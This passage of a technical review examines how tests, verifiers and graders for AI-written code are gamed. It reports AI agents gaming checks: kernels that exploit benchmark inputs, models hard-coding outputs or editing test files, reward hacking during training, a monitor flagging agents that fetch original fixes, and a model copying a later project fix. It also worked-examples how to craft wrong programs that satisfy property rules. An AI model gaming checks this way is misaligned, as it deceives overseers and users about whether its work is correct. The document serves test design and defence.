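Calling all four kernels hacks seems too harsh. Once a running product is exactly 0, it stays 0 for any finite inputs, so stopping early is a sensible optimisation. The kernel with the wrong targets could easily just have an ordinary bug. But more than four kernels may be wrong, because the judges disagreed about another 42. Eight of those used incorrect algebra whose results happened to fall within the tolerance.

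When Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs from the prompt and regenerated the four kernels, the shortcuts disappeared. Hiding the inputs may well help, but regenerating the kernels with the original prompt might also have produced different code.

The Stanford lab describes kernels that cheat by doing no work and returning memory that still holds the reference's output. They would pass on any inputs, so the benchmark has to keep that output where the kernel can't read it.

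### The price of a tighter tolerance

Du and colleagues ran the KernelBench-Verified tests on 8,215 mutants, some of which were mutated versions of whole neural networks. The tests caught 8.5 percentage points more of the mutants than the official check did. Tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 accounted for 4.5 points, and the four sets of inputs for the other 4.0. The new inputs vary in value but not in size, so they can't expose boundary faults that appear only with an uneven number of elements.

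Tightening the tolerance further leads to false rejection. When Zhang and colleagues lowered it from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. They estimate that the rounding error in a sum of N numbers grows roughly as

ε × √N

where ε is about 0.00000012 for 32-bit numbers. A sum of a million numbers would then have an error of about 0.00012, and a chain of such steps could reach 0.0006. A correct kernel could therefore fail at 0.0001, although Zhang and colleagues don't show that every kernel they lost was correct. Yet even 0.0001 is far too loose for the long softmax, whose outputs never exceed 7 millionths.

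One answer is to give each operation its own tolerance. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) sets each tolerance from the errors that correct kernels make, and in one case the result was 2,184 times tighter than the hand-picked value. According to the summary in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026), detection of planted faults rose from 73.2% to 82.4%, while the number of correct runs rejected rose from 0 to 20 out of 1,882.

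Another option is to add a property that doesn't depend on such small differences. Softmax outputs must add up to 1, so checking the sum would easily reject that kernel, whose outputs are all zeros. Shah and Shrestha use several checks that need no tolerance, such as whether a kernel gives identical results on repeated runs. Of 2,638 kernels that another project had accepted, 39.5% failed at least one of these checks, most because they turned infinities or invalid values in the input into ordinary numbers. Excluding the check for this, 8.7% failed. Shah and Shrestha argue that a replacement for a PyTorch operation should treat such values as PyTorch does, but a user whose data never contain them may not care.

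### When harsher inputs reject correct kernels

Testers can also try larger and more unusual inputs, but these magnify rounding errors. When a kernel adds large positive and negative numbers, they mostly cancel, leaving a small result with large rounding errors. The tolerance shrinks with the result, so a correct kernel can fail. Du and colleagues found that this happens in sums of 4,096 products when they multiply inputs of mixed sign by about 300. Much larger inputs are safe if they all have the same sign, because the result and the tolerance grow with the inputs.

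*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) proposed testing kernels on random inputs of widely varying size. On 24 kernels, this method caught all nine faulty ones and passed all 15 correct ones. Du and colleagues had no code to work from, so they reconstructed the method from the paper and applied it to far more kernels. Their version caught 86.2% of the mutants but rejected correct kernels 107 times, and some of those rejections may come from errors in the reconstruction. They had already made such an error with KernelBench-Verified, when they assumed its inputs were much larger than they are and correct kernels failed. Li and colleagues' boundary inputs also flagged 7 of 16 kernels labelled correct.

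On two of the benchmark's whole-network tasks, even the ordinary inputs produce rounding errors larger than the tolerance. Du and colleagues ran the PyTorch references in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and in one task the outputs differed by up to 0.74. A pass or a failure on these tasks means very little, because the 32-bit reference would fail if it were checked against the 64-bit one.

### Choosing inputs with mutants

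Du and colleagues got better results by choosing inputs for each task. They recorded which mutants each input killed and discarded any input that the correct kernel failed. They then picked the input that killed the most mutants, then the one that killed the most of the remaining mutants, and so on. To check that the chosen inputs weren't fitted to particular mutants, they also chose inputs using half of each task's mutants and scored them on the other half.

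| Inputs per task | All mutants killed | Held-out mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| Five random (official) | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| One chosen | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| Two chosen | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| Five chosen | 100.0% | 96.6% |

Two chosen inputs therefore beat five random ones by a wide margin. A good pair usually combines one ordinary random input with one aimed at a particular weakness. Random inputs are still useful, since 90 mutants failed only on them.

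The 100% follows from how the study counts mutants. It includes only those that some known input kills, so choosing enough inputs is certain to kill them all. The held-out figures are more informative, but those mutants come from the same kernels and the same 124 rules, so the chosen inputs could still miss new kinds of fault.

Du and colleagues also compared ways of generating the candidate inputs, using 1,154 mutants that the official inputs had missed. Random inputs of widely varying size killed 21.6% of them. A language model wrote inputs that killed 42.9% when its prompt said only that the tests might miss subtle bugs. When the prompt also listed fault types and safe input sizes, its inputs killed 61.0%, though it got more attempts in this case. Showing it up to ten of the actual mutants for each task gave 57.3%, so a general description of the faults worked about as well as examples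 of them.

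## What it costs to satisfy each check without solving the task

The inputs that Du and colleagues chose killed nearly all the held-out kernel mutants, but the rules that generated those mutants didn't depend on the inputs. By contrast, an agent may have information about how its program will be checked, as GPT-5.5 did when it wrote a ReLU kernel that took a shortcut only at the benchmark's exact input size. The more information an agent has, the less extra work it needs to pass with a wrong program. A check protects well against test-gaming if that extra work takes about as much effort as solving the task.

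### When the agent knows little about the check

An agent that knows nothing beyond the visible tests needs luck to pass a hidden check with a wrong program. It is more likely to succeed if the program is nearly right, such as D under the 400-year rule. Most experiments on relations and properties used faults like these, which were not designed to pass the check, so their detection rates are probably too high for an agent that knows more than the visible tests.

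If the agent knows only that someone will run its program on new inputs and compare the outputs, it can expect a table of stored answers to fail, but it can't fit its program to a comparison rule it doesn't know. Disguising the table doesn't help either. GPT-5 wrote its list of cars as a general rule, but renaming the trains still exposed it.

Very simple functions can still pass by accident. For example, a function that always returns no satisfies the 400-year rule. If a constant output satisfies a rule, that rule is a weak check even if it stays secret, unless the ordinary tests require different outputs.

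### When the agent knows the exact rules

If the agent can predict that the tester will compare y with y+400, it can change program C from `y==2024` to `y%400==24`. The new program is two characters longer, satisfies the relation and still passes the three original tests, but it misses 96 of every 97 leap years. The relation rules out nearly all the behaviours that pass the tests, but it makes gaming only slightly harder because a simple wrong program remains.

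The rule that any 400 years contain 97 leap years rejects the new program, which finds only one. Program E satisfies that rule too:

`24<=y%400<=120`

E returns yes for 97 consecutive years and no for the next 303. It returns yes when the year divided by 400 leaves a remainder from 24 to 120. The years 2023, 2024 and 1900 leave remainders of 23, 24 and 300, so E passes all three tests. It also satisfies the rule about four consecutive century years, because 100 is the only multiple of 100 in that range.

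Yet fitting the program to one more rule made it worse here. Only 24 of the 97 years that E accepts are leap years. It wrongly accepts the other 73 and misses 73 real leap years, so it is wrong for 146 of every 400 years, while a function that always returns no is wrong for only 97.

The rule "no two leap years in a row" exposes E. If the tester draws a random year and checks it together with the next one, E fails for 96 of every 400 starting years, so 100 draws will almost certainly catch it. The table shows the effect of adding more rules to the three original tests. Each row keeps the rules above it, and the second column counts behaviours on the years 1 to 10,000.

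| Added rule or test | Behaviours that pass | A wrong program that passes | Years wrong in every 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for y and y+400 | 2^397 | `y%400==24` | 96 |
| 97 leap years in any 400 | about 2^312 | `24<=y%400<=120` (program E) | 146 |
| No two leap years in a row | about 2^268 | `y%2==0 and 24<=y%400<=216` | 100 |
| The next leap year comes after 4 or 8 years | 4,466 | `y%4==0 and y%400 not in (300,308,316)` | 4 |
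| One leap year in any four century years | 3 | `y%4==0 and (y%100!=0 or y%400==100)` | 2 |
| Test that expects yes for 2000 | 1 | none | 0 |

The fourth rule constrains the program most. If 97 gaps of four or eight years add up to 400, exactly three of them must be eight years long (94 × 4 + 3 × 8 = 400). Since 2024 is a leap year, the program can accept only multiples of 4, and it must skip three of those in every 400 years. The century rule then requires the three skipped years to be century years, and the tests for 1900 and 2000 determine which ones.

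The last wrong program in the table is two characters longer than program A. By then, an agent that knows all the rules gains nothing by avoiding the task. But the tester has also almost written out the calendar, and could have used the same knowledge to write a reference solution.

Checks are harder to game on some tasks than on others. A sorting function's output must be in order and contain the same elements as the input, and these two rules determine the correct output without explaining how to sort. For most software, some wrong programs also satisfy the rules that people think of, and the simpler those programs are, the easier the check is to game.

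Ten held-out tests on random years, with answers taken from the calendar, would catch E about 99% of the time, however carefully an agent had fitted it to the rules. They would catch the last wrong program in the table only about 5% of the time, so the rules are still useful for faults that affect few inputs.

### When the agent knows the generator

If an agent knows which inputs the generator can draw, it has to satisfy the rules only on those inputs. If the generator draws years from 1 to 10,000, the 400-year rule checks no year after 10,400, and the program can return anything for later years. A table with the right answer for every year up to 10,000 would be clumsy but good enough for most users. But the ReLU kernel fails for anyone whose data contain negative numbers.

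If the agent also knows the random seed, it can work out every input in advance, and the property test is no better than a visible test suite. For example, 100 draws under the 400-year rule involve at most 200 years, few enough for the agent to hardcode the answers in a table. The tester can easily prevent this by drawing a new seed after the agent has finished. The range is harder to keep secret because the task description often implies it, so the generator should cover the inputs that users will supply.

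### When the agent writes the check

An agent that writes its own check can choose one that its program already passes, even unintentionally. If the same agent had written program B and its tests, B's perfect mutation score would be an example.

A check can't detect a fault if its expected value comes from the code that contains the fault. Canedo explains this with simple algebra. Suppose a test measures m and passes if m is within 6% of the expected value e:

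0.94 ≤ m/e ≤ 1.06

If a fault multiplies both the measured value m and the expected value e by k, the ratio km/ke is still m/e, so the test still passes however many inputs it generates. This is why the air traffic simulator's property test missed the mutant that narrowed the waiting loop. The mutant lowered an aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots. Because the turning radius is proportional to the square of the speed, this multiplied both the measured and the expected width by (200/230)², or about 0.76.

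This helps explain why the simulator's property tests added so little to the hand-written ones. Taking the expected width from published procedures fixed the problem without any new assertions (lines that compare a result with an expectation). The same three tests killed all eight extra mutants, so the mutants are better counted as one weakness.

Canedo also tried the reverse on code that keeps a flickering signal steady for up to four seconds. The original property tests kept their own count of the time and killed 18 of 19 mutants. After Canedo made them read the program's own timer, they killed 14, so the source of the expected value mattered. A full reference model added nothing, since tests based on a separate one killed the same 18 mutants as the original tests.

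A test can sometimes use a value from the program without harm. Canedo found six such cases in three of the 12 property suites. The repairs recovered 12 mutants, 11 of them from two of the cases. In those two, the program's value determined the result the test expected, so the expected result changed with the fault. All of these figures come from one simulator by one author, who wrote the code, both sets of tests and the study with help from language models. The rates may differ in other projects, but a test will still miss a fault that changes the expected result and the actual result in the same way.

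### Tests that preserve a bug

An agent can also run the program and write its output into a test as the expected value. Developers often want such tests, called regression tests, because they show when a later change alters the program's behaviour. If the output is wrong, though, the test passes anyway, and it fails once someone fixes the program.

These tests can also raise the mutation score. Suppose an agent has written program D, and a language model makes mutants of D. One mutant adds the missing exception for multiples of 400, which turns D into program A. This mutant passes the three original tests, so it survives. If the agent has to kill every survivor, it will add a test asserting that 2000 is not a leap year. The mutation score rises and D still passes, but the suite now rejects program A, which is correct.

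The security company Trail of Bits warns in *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026) that an agent could kill a mutant with a test that requires the code's existing behavior, even if that behavior is wrong. In its example, the mutant changes `priority >= 2` to `priority > 2`. An agent could kill it with a test that requires an action at priority 2, but the original comparison may itself be the bug.

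Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often this happens in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. They planted faults in 145 past changes to the large Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version without seeing the correct one.

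Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the opposite and revealed the fault. A normal test generator would have discarded those, because it keeps only tests that pass on the code it is given. Most of the remaining tests passed on both versions or failed on both.

In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optional setting, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test required that error. Charoosaei and colleagues carried such faults and tests forward through up to 49 later changes, and 83% to 91% of the tests still passed with their fault in place at the end.

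Haiku is a small model, and the faults were planted ones that the existing tests had missed, so the rates could be quite different for stronger models and ordinary bugs. But Haiku was misled just by reading the faulty code, which it hadn't written and had no reason to defend.

Other common measures don't reveal the problem. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen found that when models wrote tests from faulty code, the tests' coverage was only weakly related to whether they caught the fault.

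A very high mutation score can also cost little to reach. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote tests for Python modules, and a model then received the list of surviving mutants and wrote more tests to kill them. For one module with 187 mutants, one round of test writing killed 123. Runs with feedback killed all 187, for $0.65 when Claude wrote the extra tests and $0.19 when GPT-5.6 Terra did.

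In a second experiment with four modules, Otterson started from fixed test suites, and further rounds with Claude killed 78% of the surviving mutants on average (95% interval 59% to 94%). This was honest work, and the suites got better at detecting changes. But Otterson dropped any test that failed on the original module, which would include any test that exposed a real bug. A perfect score therefore shows that the tests record the module's behaviour in detail, whether or not that behaviour is right.

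### Proofs of almost nothing

An agent can pass a mathematical proof check without solving the task if it also decides what to prove. Dafny is a programming language with a verifier that tries to prove a program meets its stated conditions for every possible input. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes Dafny programs. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% stated no condition on the output, and only 1.9% had a condition that referred to a rule defined in the specification.

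The low figure doesn't mean Claude was gaming the verifier. The earlier system's example prompt contained no condition on the output, so Claude followed that pattern. A condition can also be meaningful without referring to a separately defined rule. But anyone who took "99.1% verified" to mean the programs were right would be badly misled.

### Evidence that agents do this on purpose

There is little direct evidence of agents deliberately gaming mutation scores or property tests. No documented case appears to exist of an agent writing worthless tests just to raise a mutation score, perhaps partly because few agents have been required to reach a particular score. The ReLU kernel clearly exploits the range of inputs its test generator produced, though that check compared outputs with a reference program instead of testing a general rule.

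The closest evidence on rules comes from formal verification. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models wrote programs together with proofs that a verifier could check. The paper describes several ways they cheated, including replacing the condition on the output with `true`, which every program satisfies. A 2026 thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, lists weak or empty specifications among the recurring failures in this field.

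*SpecRL* (2026), a method for training models to write specifications, gives no reward for trivial conditions. Without that rule, a model could score higher with an empty specification that the verifier accepts than with a meaningful one whose proof fails. The rule is a precaution and doesn't show how often models would take this shortcut.

### Keeping the check independent

The simplest protection is to stop the agent from changing the rules, as the vericoding benchmark does with its specifications. Testers can also keep some rules secret until the agent has finished. This works well the first time, but an agent that learns which rule it broke can fit its next program to that rule, as in the step from `y%400==24` to program E. Testers can keep drawing new inputs, but most functions have only a few distinct rules, so it makes sense to save some rules for the final decision and reveal only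 the others during the work.

Having someone other than the agent write the tests also helps, because an agent that misunderstands the task will probably write tests with the same misunderstanding. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, studied a 30-billion-parameter model that wrote both repairs and tests for problems from SWE-bench Verified. They trained it partly by rewarding tests that rejected known wrong repairs, and the median number of assertions per test rose from 0 to 11. When they gave the trained model's tests to an unchanged repair writer, it solved 36.5% of the problems, up from 31.9%.

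The trained model's tests rejected 91% of mutants made with familiar rules but only 74% of wrong repairs that other models had produced naturally. They also rejected 22% of correct repairs that worked differently. Results on mutants can therefore overstate how well tests catch independent mistakes, so a tester should try the tests on wrong programs from several sources and on a few different correct programs.

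It isn't clear that the second author should be a model from another company. In Otterson's second experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra killed an average of 18 percentage points more of the surviving mutants than Claude did (95% interval 4 to 35), but technical failures in one of the two set-ups explain part of the difference. An earlier analysis had found a very large advantage for the mixed pair, but almost all of it came from a length limit that cut off the more verbose model's replies.

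Separate authorship also achieves little if the second author copies expected values from the program, as Haiku did. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) avoids this by keeping the inputs from model-written tests but having a model work out the expected results from the task description. For program D, the test would keep the year 2000 as an input and take the expected answer from the calendar.

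A missing test hid a fault in Canedo's simulator. Collision-avoidance systems are supposed to send two aircraft in opposite vertical directions, but no existing test checked this. Canedo added one, and it failed on the version already in use. Two aircraft coming in to land could both be told to climb. The simulator's records of 147 earlier alerts had shown opposite directions every time because they listed the directions first chosen, not those the aircraft finally received.

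A specification can still be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a task to find the largest number in a list, with a specification that requires only a result of zero or more. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it, and the verifier can prove this. Their own system required every proof to refer to a rule in a separate specification written by a different agent, but 11.5% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests.

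## What happens when stronger tests become the training reward

A gap in a benchmark's tests inflates a score, but a gap in the tests used for training can also change the model. In a common method, the model writes several programs for the same task, and each earns a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Training then makes each program more or less likely according to its advantage, which compares its reward with those of the whole group:

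advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose three of eight leap-year programs pass, one copy of A and two of D. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.3 and each failing one gets about −0.8. Training therefore reinforces D just as strongly as A. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

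Random errors do less harm. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong programs and rejects 10% of correct ones, choosing afresh each time. A correct program then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, give the general formula for this difference:

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

Here J is 0.8, so learning is slower, though still in the right direction. But if the tests leave out the year 2000, D earns the same full reward as A every time, and further training on those tests won't separate them.

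Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on decimal sums with deliberately faulty checkers. Random errors only delayed learning. When the checker accepted every answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. Answers containing that word tended to include Python code and an invented result, so training reinforced that habit. Accepting every answer containing the word "Certainly" did less damage, because those answers usually contained proper working.

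A checker's error rate before training poorly predicted how much harm it did. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided checker initially rewarded fewer wrong answers.

### Training on three tests or on a hundred

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied accidental gaps in the tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems with an average of 3.1 tests each. MBPP+ adds an average of 105.4 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 of the problems, rewarding it in some runs for passing the original tests and in others for passing the extra tests instead. Zhang did five runs of 400 steps with each reward and kept everything else the same.

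Zhang then compared the trained models on 292 held-out problems, scoring all of them with the extra tests. The models trained on the extra tests solved 0.20 percentage points more of the problems, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. This bound is below the 1.5-point margin Zhang registered before seeing any results. The models trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more reward during training. So the weak tests made training look more successful than it was, but did not make the models measurably worse.

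The bound still allows a loss of 0.75 points, which would be a sizeable part of the 1.6 to 2.9 points that training added to held-out scores.

Before training, an audit that took little compute predicted which problems would produce the most false reward. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each problem, then measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Ranking the problems by this share gave a similar order to ranking them by false reward during training (a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 means an identical order). On the 77 training problems that the audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. About half of the false reward came from 18 problems, so repairing a few test suites could remove much of it.

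A program can fail the extra tests without being wrong. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them, using written rules and human rulings, and verified 47.57% as wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). Many of the others failed because an extra test was faulty, used an input that the task doesn't allow or required a particular convention. The share was 68.84% under the first set of rules and fell as Zhang revised them, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate of about half.

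Training apparently rewarded mistakes that the models were already making, and the models don't seem to have learned to exploit the gaps. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. In 9 of the 11 most persistent cases, among programs that passed the original tests, those from untrained models produced the same wrong outputs at least as often as those from trained models. Zhang also searched for signs of deliberate cheating and found none. If the mistakes predate training, that would also explain why the audit worked so well, and it suggests that an audit of the untrained model would miss any tricks that a model learns later.

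The experiment covers only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, 400 steps of training and short functions. Two other small models gave similar audit results, and running them for 800 steps showed no growth in false reward. For one of the two, though, the test had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise. In the train puzzles used by Helff and colleagues, however, a 7-billion-parameter model started exploiting its verifier after about 250 steps. A model too weak to find an exploit never earns reward for it, so the small-model results are weak evidence about capable agents on long tasks.

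Larger models may also gain more from better tests. *CodeContests+* (2025) reports that better tests improved a 32-billion-parameter model's results on competition problems, and *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports that tests that detect subtle bugs can greatly improve a model. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026), test suites that were better at exposing faulty programs were associated with higher scores. However, the best suite was used with a different form of reward, so the tests may not explain the whole gain.

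### Rewarding tests that catch wrong patches

Zhang rewarded only programs, but a model can also earn reward for writing tests. In the training that Mohsin and colleagues designed, the model earns reward for both a patch and its own test of that patch. The benchmark's own tests, which the model never sees, decide whether the patch is correct. Mutation rules and a separate language model then make variants of the patch. The variants that fail the benchmark's tests form a scoring set S, together with failed patches from the model's other attempts at the problem. The reward is

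R = 3 × correct + verification + 0.4 × edit + 0.2 × process

where "correct" is 1 for a correct patch and 0 otherwise. The last two terms give a little credit for editing the right place and for reproducing the bug before fixing it. The verification term scores the model's test:

verification = (killed / size of S) + 0.5 × (1 if the test kills all of S) + h

The last part, h, is −0.5 if the test accepts a wrong patch that the model itself wrote, −0.25 if it rejects a correct one, and 0 if its verdict is right. In the leap-year task, suppose S contains four wrong programs. Without the two small terms, the rewards are as follows.

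| Patch | Test | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | accepts A and kills all four | 4.5 |
| A (correct) | always fails | 4.25 |
| A (correct) | accepts A and kills three | 3.75 |
| D (wrong) | rejects D and kills all four | 1.5 |
| D (wrong) | accepts D and kills three | 0.25 |

A correct patch always earns more than a wrong one, because the other terms together can't make up the 3 points. A model that writes a wrong patch still earns more if its test exposes the error. But the formula alone over-rewards a test that always fails, since such a test kills everything in S and loses only 0.25 points for rejecting A. The trained model evidently didn't rely on such tests, because the share of correct alternative patches that its tests accepted rose from 60% to 78%. In a further experiment, penalising individual assertions for rejecting correct patches raised that share to 84%.

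The model also gets extra credit for each assertion that kills mutants. Mohsin and colleagues divide the credit for each mutant equally among the assertions that detect it, so repeating an existing check adds little credit. If the six mutants of program A count equally, the test for 2000 gets 39% of the credit because it detects four of them, including one that no other test catches. The test for 2023 detects only two, both also caught by other tests, and gets 14%.

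To find out which parts of the reward mattered, Mohsin and colleagues trained several versions from the same starting model, with the same problems and the same number of attempts. They evaluated each version on 270 SWE-bench Verified problems held out of training. Verifier precision is the share of accepted patches that are correct.

| Training | Solved at first attempt | Verifier precision |
|---|---|---|
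| Starting model | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Reward for correct patches only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| With the verification term added | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| With credit for assertions added as well | 43.0% | 41.7% |
| Same, but with that credit shuffled among assertions | 40.0% | 31.5% |

Rewarding correct patches produced more than half of the gain in solved problems but hardly improved the tests. Most of the gain in precision came with the verification term. The shuffled version did worse than the full reward, so it matters which assertions get the credit. Training with the full reward led to only about nine more solved problems than rewarding correct patches alone, so the benefit for repairs is less certain than the benefit for tests. Even after training, more than half of the patches that passed the tests were wrong.

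The gains carried over to some other benchmarks. After this training, the share of SWE-bench Pro problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 15.7% to 20.2%. Its score on SWE-PolyBench rose by 7.6 points to 31.8%, but it still solved no task completely on DeepSWE.

All of this depends on the benchmark's tests being right. If they accept a wrong variant, it never enters S, and the model earns nothing for catching it. The reward can also discourage better tests. If the model submitted one of the Django patches that fail on a numeric password, along with a test that used such a password, the patch would count as correct and the model would lose 0.25 points because its test rejected the patch.

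*Ockhamareto* (2026) uses a simpler reward for writing tests, with a weight of 0.8 on the mutation score and 0.2 on the share of tests that the reference solution passes. It leaves out coverage because a model could raise coverage with assertions that check only that a result exists.

### Whether a fixed check can last

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a model becomes more capable. Any test suite leaves out part of what people want, and training rewards a model for exploiting those omissions. The team concludes that developers must keep improving the checks as the model improves.

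The main experiment on this point compared training a coding agent with and without a monitor. The monitor read the record of each run and penalised suspicious behaviour, such as searching for the original fix. Periodically, a reviewing agent looked through recent runs for new tricks and added them to the list of behaviours the monitor checked for. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

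| Training | Passed, not flagged | Passed, but flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 40.22% | 28.57% |
| With the monitor | 60.53% | 0.56% |

The unmonitored agent passed more often in total (68.8% against 61.1%), so anyone who looked only at test results would have preferred it. But the same monitor decided which passes to flag, so a trick it missed would count as honest work. The team also didn't compare the updated monitor with a fixed one, so the experiment doesn't show that the updates were necessary.

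Stronger tests wouldn't have solved this problem either, because an agent that finds the original fix submits correct code. In a separate analysis of the agent's behaviour, runs that retrieved solution material passed 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% overall. Runs that overfitted to visible tests passed 51.62% of the time, perhaps because agents resort to this on harder problems.

A fixed check can last if the task has a complete specification. For example, a sorting function's output is correct whenever it is in order and contains exactly the same elements as the input, so even a more capable model can't find a wrong output that passes both rules. The claim that no fixed check can last is much more plausible for ordinary software, where nobody can write down every requirement.

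Developers can still remove many gaps before training starts. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) does this by fuzzing the verifier, or feeding it many generated answers designed to expose its mistakes. Ray compared deliberately faulty verifiers with stricter ones. The faulty code verifier ran only visible tests and also accepted programs that just printed the expected text. It accepted 55.7% of the wrong programs, while the strict version accepted none. In a step-by-step comparison, false acceptance fell from 55% to 26% when the verifier stopped accepting printed text, and to zero when it also ran hidden tests.

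Ray also showed that optimisation quickly finds such faults. With a faulty verifier for arithmetic answers, a simple search reached an average reward of 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 15% of the answers. These are toy experiments. Ray planted the faults and wrote the strict verifiers, so a strict verifier's perfect score shows only that it handles the mistakes Ray thought of. Stricter checks can also reject valid answers in unexpected formats.

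An audit before training can predict what kind of failure to expect, but not how bad it will be. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied 4-billion-parameter models that explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. A program could calculate exactly which reasons mattered, so the true quality of every explanation was known. One imperfect verifier checked only whether the cited reasons were enough to justify the decision, and the model trained on its reward learned to cite irrelevant reasons as well. The model's reward reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

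Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether its scores were too generous. These measurements and a short trial run predicted which kind of failure would follow. The size of the damage varied between replications, and none of the work involved code.

Repairing a verifier in advance can also help against models stronger than the one that made the repairs. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Claude Opus 5 was told to cheat, a weaker model's repairs cut Opus 5's success rate from 69.9% to 12.1%. When Opus 5 could read the repaired verifier, it still succeeded 63.1% of the time.

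Tests can therefore be both repaired before training and checked again later. According to Gupta and Joshi, the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it, which can change as the model improves. They found no training studies of how errors in agents' verifiers affect long tasks, so nobody knows how soon a repaired suite would need repairing again.

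Occasionally using an accurate checker may limit the damage from a faulty one. When Egashira and colleagues used an accurate checker on one training step in ten, models that had stopped improving too early mostly recovered. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it on every second step, and even then the models usually kept producing whatever the faulty checker rewarded.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. Zhang's audit would suit this, because it needs only a few programs per problem and a second, stronger set of tests. Developers would have to keep that second set out of the reward, since a model trained on it could learn to exploit its gaps too.

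## Cheating that no test of behaviour can see

A test suite that rejected every wrong program would still miss some cheating. An agent can submit program A, which is right about every year, without doing what the customer asked for. Mutation, metamorphic and property-based testing all depend on running programs and checking their outputs. They don't help when the outputs are right, or when the agent can change the tests.

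| What the agent did | What further tests would show | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the test for 1900 and handed in `y%4==0` | a failure, unless the agent can change those tests too | the changes to the test files |
| Copied program A from a later version of the project | nothing wrong | the record of the agent's commands |
| Had to write a reusable calendar library, but put the rule in the web page that the tests visit | nothing wrong | the structure of the code |
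| Wrote program A, but made it store every date that users enter | nothing wrong, unless somebody thought to test for it | the code, read by someone who knows what the users need |

### Altered tests and graders

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to pass the tests on programming-contest problems by any means necessary. When the model could edit the test file, 98.2% of its shortcuts changed the tests. When the file was read-only, the model could still hard-code the expected outputs. Because the prompt encouraged cheating, these results don't show how often the model would cheat unprompted. With a neutral prompt and read-only tests, 0.9% of 4,000 attempts contained a shortcut.

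Read-only test files therefore block the easiest way to cheat and leave special-casing, which new inputs can usually expose. But honest agents also need to change tests. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, notes that agents commonly add tests or update expected outputs when they change how a program works. The clearest signs of cheating are removed checks and tests that now accept more outputs. An evaluator can let the agent edit its own copy of the tests, then grade the work with the original copy and have someone read the changes.

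The grader also needs protection. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined 456 agent runs from three benchmarks, including some in which people had prompted the agent to cheat, and worked out which cheats various protections would have prevented. Running the grader in a separate environment would have blocked each of four kinds of exploit, such as reading hidden answers or changing files that the grader relies on, in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. Making task files read-only would have prevented changes to files that the grader relies on in only about a third of the affected tasks.

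None of the protections studied helped when the grader's criteria were too weak or when it treated a crash as a pass. Treating crashes as passes also made some of GenProg's PHP repairs look successful. In one theorem-proving task, the grader ran separately and rebuilt the project from the agent's submission, but the submission switched off the check a proof had to pass to count, and the agent got full marks.

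### Copied answers

When a benchmark uses problems that developers have already fixed, the agent may be able to find the fix. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a Django task in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the project's history, found the later fix and submitted the same code, including the explanatory comments. Because the patch copies the developers' own fix, it would pass any further tests.

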